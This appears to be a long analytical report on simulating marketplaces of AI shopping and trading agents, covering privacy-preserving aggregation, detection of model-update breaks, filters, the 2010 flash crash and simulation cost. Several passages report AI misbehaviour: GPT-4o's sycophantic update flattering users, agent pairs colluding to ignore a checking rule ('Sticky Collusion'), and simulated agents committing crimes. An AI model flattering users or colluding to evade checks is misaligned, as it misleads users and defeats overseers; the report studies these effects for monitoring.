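Each company adds up the shares it receives and announces the sum. The last four digits of the total of these sums give the answer, 1,000. B has seen only 2,500, one random-looking share of A's number, and can infer nothing from it about the number itself, 200.

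*Private Agent-Based Modeling* (Chopra, Quera-Bofarull et al., 2024) uses this method to run an entire simulation. In many agent-based models, an individual's next state depends only on its current state, the model's parameters and the sum of its neighbours' influences. In an epidemic, that sum is the infection risk from everyone the person meets. Each person's device could therefore keep that person's health data and receive only the combined risk. Calibration works similarly. The effect of a small parameter change on total infections is the sum of its effects on individuals, so the devices can calculate it together and the modeller can adjust the parameter without seeing anyone's data.

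The team demonstrated the method on a simulated epidemic in Oxford with more than 150,000 people. The method adds no noise, so protecting privacy does not reduce accuracy. Chopra has since proposed using it to link simulations to real people through their phones.

In a basic sum, every participant sends a share to every other, so 10,000 agents would exchange about 100 million messages for a single total. Exchanging shares only within small neighbourhoods keeps this manageable, as would letting each company add up its own agents first. All participants must follow the rules and stay online until the sum is complete, and the method cannot detect whether a company entered a false number. Calibration works only with differentiable simulators.

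The result itself can also reveal private data. If only A and B took part, each could subtract its own number from the total and learn the other's. In the marketplace model, each agent looks at just one other agent per round, so the "sum" would be that agent's choice. Participants would also need to add noise, and would face the same trade-off as before.

### What totals leave out

**Rare behaviour** is lost first, because minimum cluster sizes and noise are meant to hide small groups. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For its own safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without the minimum sizes or the final audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. An operator looking for the few agents that started a crash would need similar access, which the companies holding the logs have good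 reasons to refuse.

Clustering agents by similar behavior loses information about which agents affect each other. If 500 agents start selling in the same minute, the total does not show whether they copied one another or reacted to the same news. A record of which agents saw each other's actions would help, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million possible pairs, and differential privacy is meant to conceal contact between two agents. A company could instead publish an average, such as how much more likely an agent is to wait after seeing another one wait, but it could calculate this only for pairs in which it can see both agents.

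Separate hourly counts don't show the sequence of each agent's actions. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 agents are waiting every hour. They could be the same 5,000 all day, or every agent could be alternating between waiting and buying. The hourly counts would be identical, but a price cut aimed at patient buyers would work only in the first case. Counting how many agents switch each hour would distinguish the two cases but require some extra *ε*. Longer histories soon become impossible to publish because too few agents share each one. Over ten hours there are 1,024 possible patterns of waiting and buying, which leaves fewer than 10 agents per pattern if they are evenly spread, well below a minimum group size of 50. Over a full day there are nearly 17 million patterns, so almost every agent's history could be unique.

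## Sudden changes when the underlying AI model is replaced

When an AI company replaces a model overnight, most of a twin's earlier data describe agents that no longer exist. Statisticians call a sudden change in how data are generated a **structural break**.

A single update to a vendor's model can change 5,000 agents on the same day if they all run on it. People seldom all change at once. If 5,000 human buyers changed their habits at an even rate over a year, about 14 would change each day, and most filters could track the change. When OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT with a single default personality, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

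### Telling a break from other changes

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which the same version of a model changed 2.8% or 7.0% of its answers when asked the same questions again. A difference between versions has to exceed this **noise** to count as evidence of change.

Gradual drift builds up over many rounds, as when agents copy one another. A change in the mix of users can move an average even if no agent behaves differently, so the operator should compare the same agents before and after. If those agents all change suddenly at the same time and stay changed, a break is likely. News of a sale could also cause a sudden change, but it should affect agents on every model, while replacing a model directly affects only the agents that use it.

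#### When the date is known

The **Chow test** asks whether two separate fits, one before the date and one after, describe the data much better than a single fit. Let *S* be the sum of squared errors for the single fit, *S*₁ and *S*₂ the sums for the separate fits, *k* the number of parameters in each fit, and *n* the number of observations:

*F* = [(*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / *k*] / [(*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2*k*)]

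Suppose the marketplace's operator has 20 hourly surveys from before an update and 20 from after it, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. The simulation's forecasts are right on average before the update and 2 points too low on average after it. Typical values would be *S* = 192 and *S*₁ + *S*₂ = 152. The only parameter is the average miss, so *F* is 40 / 4 = 10. *F* would exceed about 4.1 only 5% of the time by chance, so this looks like a break. A shift of 1 point would typically give an *F* of 2.5, which is too low to distinguish a break from chance.

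The test assumes independent errors. Each round starts from the previous one, so the share of agents holding off violates this assumption, and the operator should test the forecast errors instead.

#### When the date is unknown

The **Bai–Perron method** tries many possible break dates, finds the set that gives the smallest sum of squared errors, and adds another break only if the fit improves enough. Because it searches so many dates, it requires stronger evidence of a break than the Chow test does. It also needs enough data after each break, so it is more useful for reconstructing past model changes than for detecting new ones as they happen.

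**CUSUM**, short for cumulative sum, works on live data. It adds up forecast misses and raises an alarm when the total *C* crosses a threshold:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − 0.5)

Here *e*ₜ is the latest miss in standard deviations. Subtracting 0.5 keeps ordinary misses from accumulating, and a second total covers misses in the other direction. With a threshold of 4, a false alarm occurs about once every 168 surveys, or once a week if surveys are hourly. A lasting shift of one standard deviation, here 2 points, takes about 8 hours to detect. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces false alarms to one every 19 days but increases the delay to about 10 hours. The longer delay may be acceptable to an operator who tracks 100 quantities, since a threshold of 4 would produce about 14 false alarms a day. A jump of 20 points would exceed either threshold at the first survey.

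These delays assume that the misses persist. A filter that corrects itself quickly can absorb a small shift before the total reaches the threshold.

#### Watching the model itself

An operator can also test the language model directly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software reaches a company's models. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. In experiments on small models, this method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly testing would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices.

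Over more than four months, the test flagged 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Its threshold was very cautious, at 12 standard deviations above the usual level, so it probably missed smaller changes. The test compares the latest 24 readings with the 24 before, so a change can take up to a day to show fully. Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through one large gateway returned the probabilities the test needs. An alarm doesn't show whether agents will buy differently, but the operator could respond by lowering its own CUSUM threshold for a day or two.

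### What can change

| Change | What happens | Possible effect in the marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Agents move to a different model | Every fitted parameter may be wrong |
| Fine-tuning | The vendor trains the existing model further | Agents know much the same but choose differently |
| New system instructions | The vendor or deployer edits the standing text that precedes each user's request | Agents give price more or less weight |
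| New tools | Agents gain a new source of information or kind of action | Agents wait for sale dates they could not see before |

Any of these can be a **silent update**, which Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define in *Silent Updates* as a change that materially affects behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. They point out that rules on AI mostly concern the model, while many changes happen in the software around it. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the version of the Grok chatbot on the social network X had three incidents involving altered system instructions in 2025.

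A short instruction can change an agent's behavior as much as a new model can. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents choose among eight products in a mock shop. With GPT-4.1, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by about 20%. When they added one sentence telling the model that the user was price sensitive, the same cut raised the odds by 165%.

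### Measured changes between versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early evidence of these changes. It tested whether the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could tell if numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. On numbers without small factors, GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, so its ability had hardly changed. The accuracy figures above come from a revised test in which half the numbers were composite. Many of those were even, and the March version could recognise them from the last digit. The critics also noted that Chen and colleagues had marked down GPT-4's code for extra text around it without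 checking whether the code was correct. But they agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and behaviour is what matters for a simulation. An agent that switches its default answer from "buy" to "wait" changes the market even if its ability is unchanged.

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, described in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows how quickly several changes can follow one another. The update, released on 24 and 25 April, made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The update had looked good in OpenAI's own tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Each part of it had also seemed beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they might have caused the problem.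 OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Shopping agents provide more direct evidence. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the release version, Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same products. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a washing machine lost 26. The preview had slightly favoured products in the bottom row of the page, while the release version favoured the top row. A seller would have seen demand fall sharply without changing its product or price.

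Strategic behaviour can change just as much. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In games where players gain by cooperating but can exploit each other, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time, GPT-4.1 Mini 39% and GPT-5 Mini 6%. Across Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8% to 57%. The ability to coordinate differed much less between models, so a test of coordination would not have revealed these changes.

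Evidence of large silent updates is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, all on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The effect was strong in May but exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper concludes that only a silent update could plausibly explain the change, but a fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a comparison of ChatGPT-5 with itself two months later, which found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Both tests used the same model name, but the provider may have switched that name to an updated version in between.

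### How far behind a filter falls

Suppose a swap raises the share of agents holding off from 30% to 50%, where it stays. The operator surveys users every hour, and its simulation predicts no change from one hour to the next. With a fixed gain *K*, each survey removes a fraction *K* of the remaining error, so after *n* cycles the error is

20 × (1 − *K*)ⁿ

With a gain of 0.1, the error takes 22 cycles to fall below 2 points. With a gain of 0.5, it takes four. But the higher gain also lets more survey noise into the estimate. If *R* is the variance of a survey, the noise variance of the estimate settles at

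*R* × *K* / (2 − *K*)

With *R* = 4, this is 0.21 for a gain of 0.1 and 1.33 for a gain of 0.5, about six times as much. An operator who used the higher gain to prepare for an occasional model swap would have to accept the larger value in every week without one.

| Method | Error left after 1 cycle | After 4 cycles | After 22 cycles | Typical survey noise in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.1 | 18 points | 13 points | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
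| Gain of 0.5 | 10 points | 1.3 points | Near zero | 1.2 points |
| Gain of 0.1, reset at the swap | 0.2 points | Near zero | Near zero | 2 points at first, then falling towards 0.5 |

The last row shows what an operator can do if it knows the date of the swap. Since the gain is *P* / (*P* + *R*), a gain of 0.1 implies a forecast variance *P* of about 0.44. After the swap, the operator no longer has good reason to assume a variance that small. If it thinks the share could easily move by 20 points, it adds 20² = 400 to *P*, which raises the gain for the next survey to 0.99. The filter then automatically lowers the gain to 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26 over the following three surveys as the forecast variance shrinks.

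An unnecessary reset does fairly little harm. It raises the estimate's typical error from about 0.6 points to 2, and the error then shrinks over the following hours. An operator could therefore reset after every announced release and every serious alarm, but not after each of 14 false alarms a day.

If the new model also reacts differently to prices, the operator has to widen the uncertainty in the price sensitivity *b* as well as reset the share. If the standard deviation of *b* goes from 0.005 to 0.02, the uncertainty it adds to a forecast for a 5% price rise grows from 2.5 points to 10. This uncertainty will stay large until prices move, and the operator should report it even though a narrow forecast would look better.

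*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter version for a company's own agents. After a model change, the company suspends the agent, discards the old baseline and recent data, and reinstates it only after it passes a new validation. A marketplace could not realistically suspend half its buyers, but it could stop the twin from triggering automatic measures until the twin's forecasts had proved accurate again.

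### When a release seems to change nothing

Many releases cause no visible break, so resetting after each one may seem excessive. Chen and colleagues cite ChatLog, which found mostly small shifts (below 5%) in ChatGPT's performance on common benchmarks. In Affonso's study, four leading Anthropic models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time. Anthropic's data on how long its programming agent works without stopping showed a smooth trend across releases. Allouah and colleagues found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 between August and September 2025.

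This is a good reason to keep old parameters as a starting point, but it is weaker evidence that replacing the model is harmless. In their second round, Allouah and colleagues retested models under the same names, so their results show that a version can stay stable, not that its successor will behave the same way. A new release can also change a quantity that isn't being measured, such as *b* while prices are flat, and leave the measured one unchanged.

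### Effects that appear only in groups

A small change in how each agent behaves can greatly change how a population behaves. Suppose a new model copies another agent's last choice as before, but in one decision out of 200 it waits regardless of what it has seen. A tester who watched one agent make 200 decisions would expect to see this about once and probably ignore it. But if all 10,000 agents in the marketplace use the new model, each of these decisions can spread as other agents copy it. With flat prices, the share of agents waiting would rise from 30% to about 58% in 100 rounds.

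Experiments with real models show other group effects. Emergence AI's *Emergence World* placed AI agents in a simulated society for 15 days. Agents running on Claude committed no crimes when they had a world to themselves, but committed some when they shared one with other models. The crime counts come from one representative run, though the company reports similar overall behaviour in others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) also warns that a model can do well in standard tests and still destabilise cooperation when many copies interact.

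The effect of a swap can also depend on how many agents have switched. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested six-agent groups that mixed two models in a game where members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent played with Qwen3 agents, 23% of groups succeeded. The success rate rose to 70% with two Claude agents and 100% with five. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents made almost no difference to Qwen3 groups until they filled five of the six places, when the success rate rose to 37%.

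Existing agents keep their history when the underlying model is swapped, so a test that starts fresh misses the effect of that history. *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) switched the model between sessions of a longer task and found that the new model picked up search and reasoning habits from its predecessor's records. On shopping tasks, a small Qwen model scored about 35 percentage points higher with a larger model's history than with its own. The agents that weren't swapped also keep their memories. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had learned to ignore a checking rule. When a different model replaced one agent, the pair usually resumed the behaviour as long as the reward for it continued. A swap could therefore have a smaller effect on the first day than a week later, once the new model has built up its own history.

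### Preparing for the next release

**Advance notice** of a model change gives the operator the date it needs for a Chow test and a reset, but providers have so far given notice inconsistently. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine AI providers they examined offered dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two published which version each general name pointed to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in 19 months. No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one the provider had evaluated.

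The vendor's calendar is not enough on its own, because a model's withdrawal date can differ between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. Abraham and Bucknall would also require providers to log changes to system instructions, tools and routing, which a notice about model versions would not cover. After its 2025 withdrawal, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. Outside tests can provide a partial check. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one that distinguishes 42 model versions with eight questions at over 95% accuracy, but also cites a finding that such tests do not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

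**Staged release** limits the damage and leaves some agents on the old model for comparison. But the comparison can fail when agents influence each other. Suppose 5% of the marketplace's agents receive the new model that sometimes waits regardless. After 100 rounds, the total share holding off would have risen from 30% to only about 32%, well within the drift that chance produces. In any one round, the new agents would wait only about 0.35 percentage points more often than the old ones, because the old agents copy them. A vendor could easily conclude that the model was safe and release it to everyone. Releasing it to groups that rarely interact, such as whole regional marketplaces, would give a clearer comparison.

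**Running both models side by side in simulation** can test full adoption before it happens. An operator could simulate 10,000 agents on each version, and the rise to 58% would stand out. Running 100 rounds would take a million model decisions per version, and the accuracy of the result would depend on how well the simulation reproduces copying. *Shachi* (2025) ran a similar, smaller test that swapped the model behind 100 simulated workers and consumers over 240 simulated months, and the economies developed differently. Because of the inherited habits that Choi and colleagues found, the simulated agents should start with copies of real agents' memories where privacy allows. The test should also include mixed populations, since a release rarely reaches everyone at once.

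Side-by-side tests can also find simpler faults. In a small manual trial across versions of Claude, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions returned data in the wrong format or wrote code in the wrong programming language. In a marketplace, a format error could make orders fail, which would look like agents deciding not to buy.

A library of fitted versions stores the parameters for each model so that the operator doesn't have to start again when the model changes. Allouah and colleagues' estimates could serve as entries. In September 2025, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 20% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 18% with GPT-4.1, so one price parameter might do for both. But an extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating raised the odds by 63% and 120% respectively, so ratings would need separate values. When a vendor restores an old version, as OpenAI did in 2025,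 the operator can load the old entry. If the operator doesn't know which version is running, it can run a simulation for each entry and give the most weight to the simulations with the best recent forecasts.

A new model has no entry in the library, and its predecessor's entry can be a poor substitute. For example, cooperation fell from GPT-4.1 Mini to GPT-5 Mini. The effect of an upgrade also depends on the software around the model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that the same model upgrade raised one programming agent's score more than twice as much as it raised either of two others'. The library would therefore need an entry for each combination of model, agent software and common instructions. With 10 models, 10 agent products and 5 kinds of instruction, it would need 500 entries, and many would cover too few agents to be fitted reliably.

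## Whether re-simulation can keep pace with fast adaptation

A library of fitted models is useful only if the twin can load the right one and finish a forecast before the agents change again. Agents can change within minutes, even without a vendor update, because they react to prices, news and one another. Two durations therefore matter. The **cycle time** is the delay between an event in the marketplace and a decision based on a simulation that accounts for it. The **adaptation time** is how long the agents' behaviour takes to change substantially.

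### Where the time goes

A cycle has five steps. The durations below are invented examples for two marketplaces, one where staff check the results and one that has automated everything.

| Step | What happens | With staff | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies send counts of waiting agents | 10 min | 5 s |
| Cleaning | Software removes duplicates and flags odd values | 5 min | 5 s |
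| Assimilation | The filter corrects the ensemble | 5 min | 5 s |
| Ensemble simulation | The runs project the next hour | 30 min | 5 s |
| Decision | The operator changes a fee or pauses trading | 10 min | 5 s |
| Total | | 60 min | 25 s |

A faster simulator shortens only one of these steps. Even if the ensemble ran instantly, the cycle with staff would still take half an hour. In some systems, reporting alone takes too long. US brokers' trading records, for example, are not due until the next morning. If each hour-long cycle starts only when the last one ends, the latest decision always rests on data one to two hours old.

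### How quickly an observation loses its value

Suppose the share of agents holding off moves around a long-run average, and each departure from that average fades exponentially. The correlation between the share now and the share observed a time *t* ago is then

*ρ* = *e*^(−*t*/*τ*)

The time constant *τ* measures how slowly behaviour changes. If *τ* is one day, an hour-old observation has a correlation of *e*^(−1/24) = 0.96 with current behaviour. If *τ* is ten minutes, the correlation is *e*^(−6), or about 0.002.

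The best forecast from an old observation starts at the long-run average and adds *ρ* times the observed departure. Its typical error is *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the share. With a *σ* of 10 percentage points, the errors are:

| Age of a perfect observation | Error if *τ* is one day | Error if *τ* is ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 0.2 points | 2.8 points |
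| 5 minutes | 0.8 points | 8.0 points |
| 1 hour | 2.8 points | 10.0 points |
| 18 hours | 8.8 points | 10.0 points |

With the ten-minute constant, an hour-old survey is no more informative than the long-run average. An operator who treated the survey as current would typically be off by about 14 points, more than one who ignored it. The operator would need the 25-second cycle to match the accuracy that an hourly cycle achieves on slow agents.

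The formula applies only to changes that the simulation cannot predict. If orders rise every day at noon, or if agents respond to a price cut in a known way, the simulation can carry an old observation forward, as a weather model does. The operator should therefore estimate *τ* from how fast the twin's corrections lose their effect rather than from how busy the agents look. The operator should also expect *τ* to vary, because behaviour can speed up just when a forecast is most needed.

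### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes how this crash unfolded. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 stock index that trades on the Chicago exchange CME.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:30 p.m. | The value of waiting buy orders for the E-mini is 55% below its early-morning level |
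| 2:32 | A fund's software starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
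| About 3:00 | Most prices are back to normal |

The fund's software aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought contracts and soon traded many of them back and forth among themselves. That raised the volume, so the fund's software sold faster.

#### Months to reconstruct it

In the ten days after the crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC gathered and analysed data on the more than 19 billion shares traded that day, according to its commissioner Caroline Crenshaw (2023). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final report to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. An SEC official quoted in FinTech Futures' *Market surveillance* said rebuilding the order books for thousands of stocks took nearly four months.

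Much of that time went into building tools, so a repeat should take far less. The SEC now collects about a billion records a day, timestamped to the microsecond, according to its *MIDAS* web page. But faster collection does not help if the data omit something important. Almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) charged a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to it. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders on several days, including the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). A co-author of the 2010 report told Bloomberg, in an article carried by Gulf Times, that the regulators' study of these futures had relied mainly on completed trades. Such data do not include orders that a trader places and then cancels. A twin fed the same data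 would have had the same gap, however short its cycle.

#### What a live simulation could have done

A twin on the hourly cycle would not have delivered a forecast that included the fund's selling until 3:32 p.m., half an hour after most prices had recovered. A twin on the 25-second cycle would have completed about ten updates during the steepest part of the fall, though late data would have slowed some of them. For more than five minutes from 2:44 p.m., New York Stock Exchange quotes in 1,665 securities arrived 5 to 20 seconds late or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).

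WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* cites an analyst who thought real-time monitoring would have given more than a minute's warning before the worst falls in some stocks. FINRA replied that real-time data are less reliable than corrected data. Software can act within a minute, but people would hardly have time to check whether the alarm is genuine.

Ten updates are useful only if the simulated traders behave like the real ones, and the evidence on this is partly encouraging. Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, and his co-authors sorted more than 15,000 accounts that traded the E-mini that day into six categories. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash, but that their response to the selling made prices more volatile. *The Flash Crash*, a summary of the research, adds that these traders followed the same pattern as on the previous three days, with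 small holdings and high volume. Their rules had not changed even though the market had changed within minutes, so a simulation calibrated on 3–5 May could have represented them fairly well.

Other traders were harder to model. The joint report found that many firms' automated systems stopped trading during the sharp fall in prices, and data from calm days would have contained little evidence of when they would stop. The twin would also have needed the instructions the fund gave its software, and nobody was collecting those instructions.

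At 2:30 p.m., a live simulation could plausibly have shown at most that the market had become fragile and roughly how far a sale of a given size would push the price. It could not have predicted that such a sale would start two minutes later.

### Faster simulators

Conventional simulation has become much faster. Chopra's Large Population Models cut the time to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers from 50 hours to 5 minutes, a 600-fold speed-up, and they also calibrate faster.

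Much of the gain comes from computing everyone's interactions together on graphics processors. This works if the order of events within a step does not matter. For example, a person's risk of catching an infection during a day depends on their total exposure. In a market, however, the first seller gets a better price than the last, so the steps would have to be very short.

Chopra also made it cheaper to include language models by grouping simulated people into types, such as an age group with a certain income, querying the model several times for what a person of each type would do, and sampling each individual's action from those answers. Simulating 90 steps for all 8.4 million people cost $500. Querying the model separately for each person at each step would have taken 756 million queries. The method suits people whose choices depend mostly on a few known attributes. But shopping agents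 of the same type may have different instructions and memories, and a group that is too broad would average over those differences.

*TeraAgent* (Breitwieser, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) ran the largest simulation, with 501.51 billion agents on 84,096 processor cores of the Dutch national supercomputer. It used 92 terabytes of memory and took 147 seconds per step. The team ran ten steps to show that a simulation of this size was possible.

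A simulator that can handle large simulations is not necessarily fast. When Breitwieser and colleagues ran the same simulation on 16 times as many machines, it ran only about 6 to 8 times as fast, partly because the machines had to wait for one another. Their method also divides space into regions and relies on agents affecting only their neighbours, as cells in a tissue do, whereas a price affects every trader at once.

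These agents follow simple rules. In the largest run, each core updated about 40,000 agents a second, whereas a language model may take several seconds to make one decision.

### The cost of running the agents' own models

A simulation could avoid simple rules by running copies of the real agents' language models, but each simulated decision would then take about as much computation as a real one. Suppose the marketplace of 10,000 agents has a round every three minutes and the operator wants to forecast the next hour, or 20 rounds, with an ensemble of 100 runs. That requires

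100 × 10,000 × 20 = 20 million decisions

The real agents make 200,000 decisions in that hour, so one forecast needs 100 times as much computation as the marketplace itself. At a tenth of a cent per decision, the forecast would cost $20,000. Running a new forecast every round would need 2,000 times the marketplace's computation.

With more hardware, the 100 runs could execute in parallel, but the rounds within each run must happen in sequence. If an agent takes 6 seconds to decide, 20 rounds take at least two minutes. The simulation can get ahead of the marketplace only because the real agents spend most of each round waiting. If they made decisions without waiting, a simulation running the same models at the same speed could never get ahead.

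### When a cheap surrogate is enough

An operator could instead fit a simple rule to the language model's decisions and simulate agents that follow it. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) tested when this works. The method collects a few hundred to a few thousand decisions from a language model, fits a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to them, and runs any number of agents with that rule on a laptop.

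The main test used EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language-model households decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Its designers reported a correlation of −0.62 between unemployment and inflation. Itkin's surrogate, fitted to a DeepSeek model's individual decisions rather than to this correlation, produced −0.67. Three thousand decisions cost $0.44, and at that price an operator could refit a surrogate within minutes of every model release.

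It would need to, because the result depended heavily on the model and the prompt. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84, and the DeepSeek model gave only −0.43 when the prompt did not ask it to reason first.

EconAgent reproduces a known relationship between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.92. Itkin also tested households that decided whether to work by tossing a coin, and they produced a correlation of −0.998. Output in this simulation is almost entirely determined by how many people work, so the match does not show that EconAgent's agents behave realistically. An operator validating a twin should run the same check with random agents.

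#### What the agents see

Whether a surrogate works depends mainly on what each agent sees. If all agents react to the same number, such as a market price, one average rule describes the population well. The remaining error is random and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so a population a hundred times larger has a tenth of the error.

If agents belong to separate communities that each see their own version of the signal, more agents do not help. For a roughly linear response, the error settles at about

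√(2*v* / π*B*)

where *B* is the number of communities and *v* is the variance of their responses. Suppose the agents of each broker read that broker's own news feed, and the responses vary between brokers with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error is about 1.8 points with 5 brokers and 0.4 with 80, whether there are 10,000 agents or a million. Giving each community its own average repaired this in Itkin's tests. If agents react only to particular neighbours, the error depends on the network and can even grow with the population.

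The average can also be misleading when the response is strongly curved. Suppose 10% of agents hold off if they think prices have risen by 1%, 50% if they think the rise is 3%, and 60% if they think it is 5%. If every agent thinks the rise is 3%, half hold off. If half the agents think it is 1% and half think it is 5%, the average is still 3%, but only 35% hold off. Itkin had predicted that individual misperceptions would cancel out in a large population. They did not cancel out in agents' decisions about whether to work, where an error of 1.8 percentage points remained at every population size from 100 to 3,200 agents. Itkin attributed the error to this kind of curvature only after seeing the result.

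When Itkin repeated the test on 13 sets of answers from models by five companies, the main predictions about shared and community signals held for 12 of them. The amount of curvature differed between models, so swapping the model could make an adequate surrogate inadequate.

The surrogate failed on TwinMarket, a simulated stock market, even though a crash seems to be a favourable case because everyone sees the same price. TwinMarket's language-model investors produce extreme price moves more often than a normal distribution would predict. Itkin's fitted traders followed trends and copied their peers, as the language models did, but extreme moves remained rare until Itkin strengthened the effect of each trade on the price. An operator would have to estimate that effect from market data, because it depends on how many other orders are waiting and questioning a language model cannot reveal it.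 The effect can also change within minutes, as it did when buy orders disappeared in 2010.

All these tests compared surrogates with other simulations. A surrogate that matches EconAgent perfectly would still differ from a real economy wherever EconAgent does.

### Slow aggregates and scenarios computed in advance

A twin does not have to follow every action. In the marketplace, thousands of agents may change their minds in a round, but when they copy one another at random, the number holding off typically changes by only about 46. Other useful quantities, such as the number of agents running on each language model or the spending limits their users set, change even more slowly. The high-frequency traders of 2010 are a real example of agents that acted fast under steady rules.

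The operator can therefore split the work between night and day. Overnight, it could simulate 100 scenarios that combine 5 sizes of sale, 5 levels of waiting buy orders and 4 shares of agents running on the same language model. During the day, software would only need to measure current conditions and look up the nearest scenario, which takes milliseconds. The slow simulations would then have to keep pace only with changes in the agents' rules, which may hold for weeks, while the lookup keeps pace with the market. At 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, CME could have learned from such a table that it should prepare for larger price moves than in the morning.

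Agents that learn from one another could adapt too fast for this approach. Suppose one agent discovers a profitable tactic, and each agent using it passes it on to one new agent per three-minute round. The number of users doubles every round, so the tactic reaches nearly all 10,000 agents in about 14 rounds, or 42 minutes. After 21 minutes only 128 agents use it, and a survey of 600 would find about 8 of them. An hourly survey could find no agents using the tactic at one o'clock and every sampled agent using it at two. The overnight table would not help either, because none of its scenarios would include the tactic.

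It is unclear how common such rapid learning will be. Agents on Moltbook barely adapted to one another, but they had less to gain from copying than a trading agent would. Aggregates can also change quickly. In 2010 the price of the whole index fell by more than 5% in under five minutes while some of the most active traders kept to their usual rules. A twin has a reasonable chance of following a fast-changing state if it already has the right rules, but little chance of learning new rules that quickly.

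### Pauses and limits that need no forecast

CME's pause didn't require a model of anyone's behaviour. The exchange's software briefly stops trading when the next trades would trigger a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price outside a preset range. The E-mini steadied as soon as trading resumed, while many individual stocks without such a pause kept falling. This suggests that the pause steadied the E-mini, though one event cannot prove it.

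Regulators also began responding to the crash before they understood it. By 20 May 2010, the SEC was working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual stocks, though its investigation was still at an early stage. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require brief pauses like its own in other markets, along with uniform price limits for shares and the products based on them.

Similar protections already exist for AI agents. Pathak and Jain's monitoring system took a median of 127 milliseconds to respond automatically to an agent's action. It prevented 98% of deliberate rule violations, compared with 27% for a dashboard without automatic enforcement. It also includes a circuit breaker that isolates any agent with too many violations in a short period until a person resets it. But the system wrongly acted against 0.9% of legitimate operations, which would mean about 18,000 mistakes an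 hour at the marketplace's rate of 2 million interactions. The system would also miss a crash in which every agent sells within the rules.

| Measure | Time to act | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | Under a second | Current prices and orders | Also stops harmless trading, which may move elsewhere |
| Limit on each agent's orders | Always active | A reliable identity for each agent | Users can split orders among several agents |
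| Scenarios computed in advance | Seconds | Stable rules and current conditions | Misses new behaviour |
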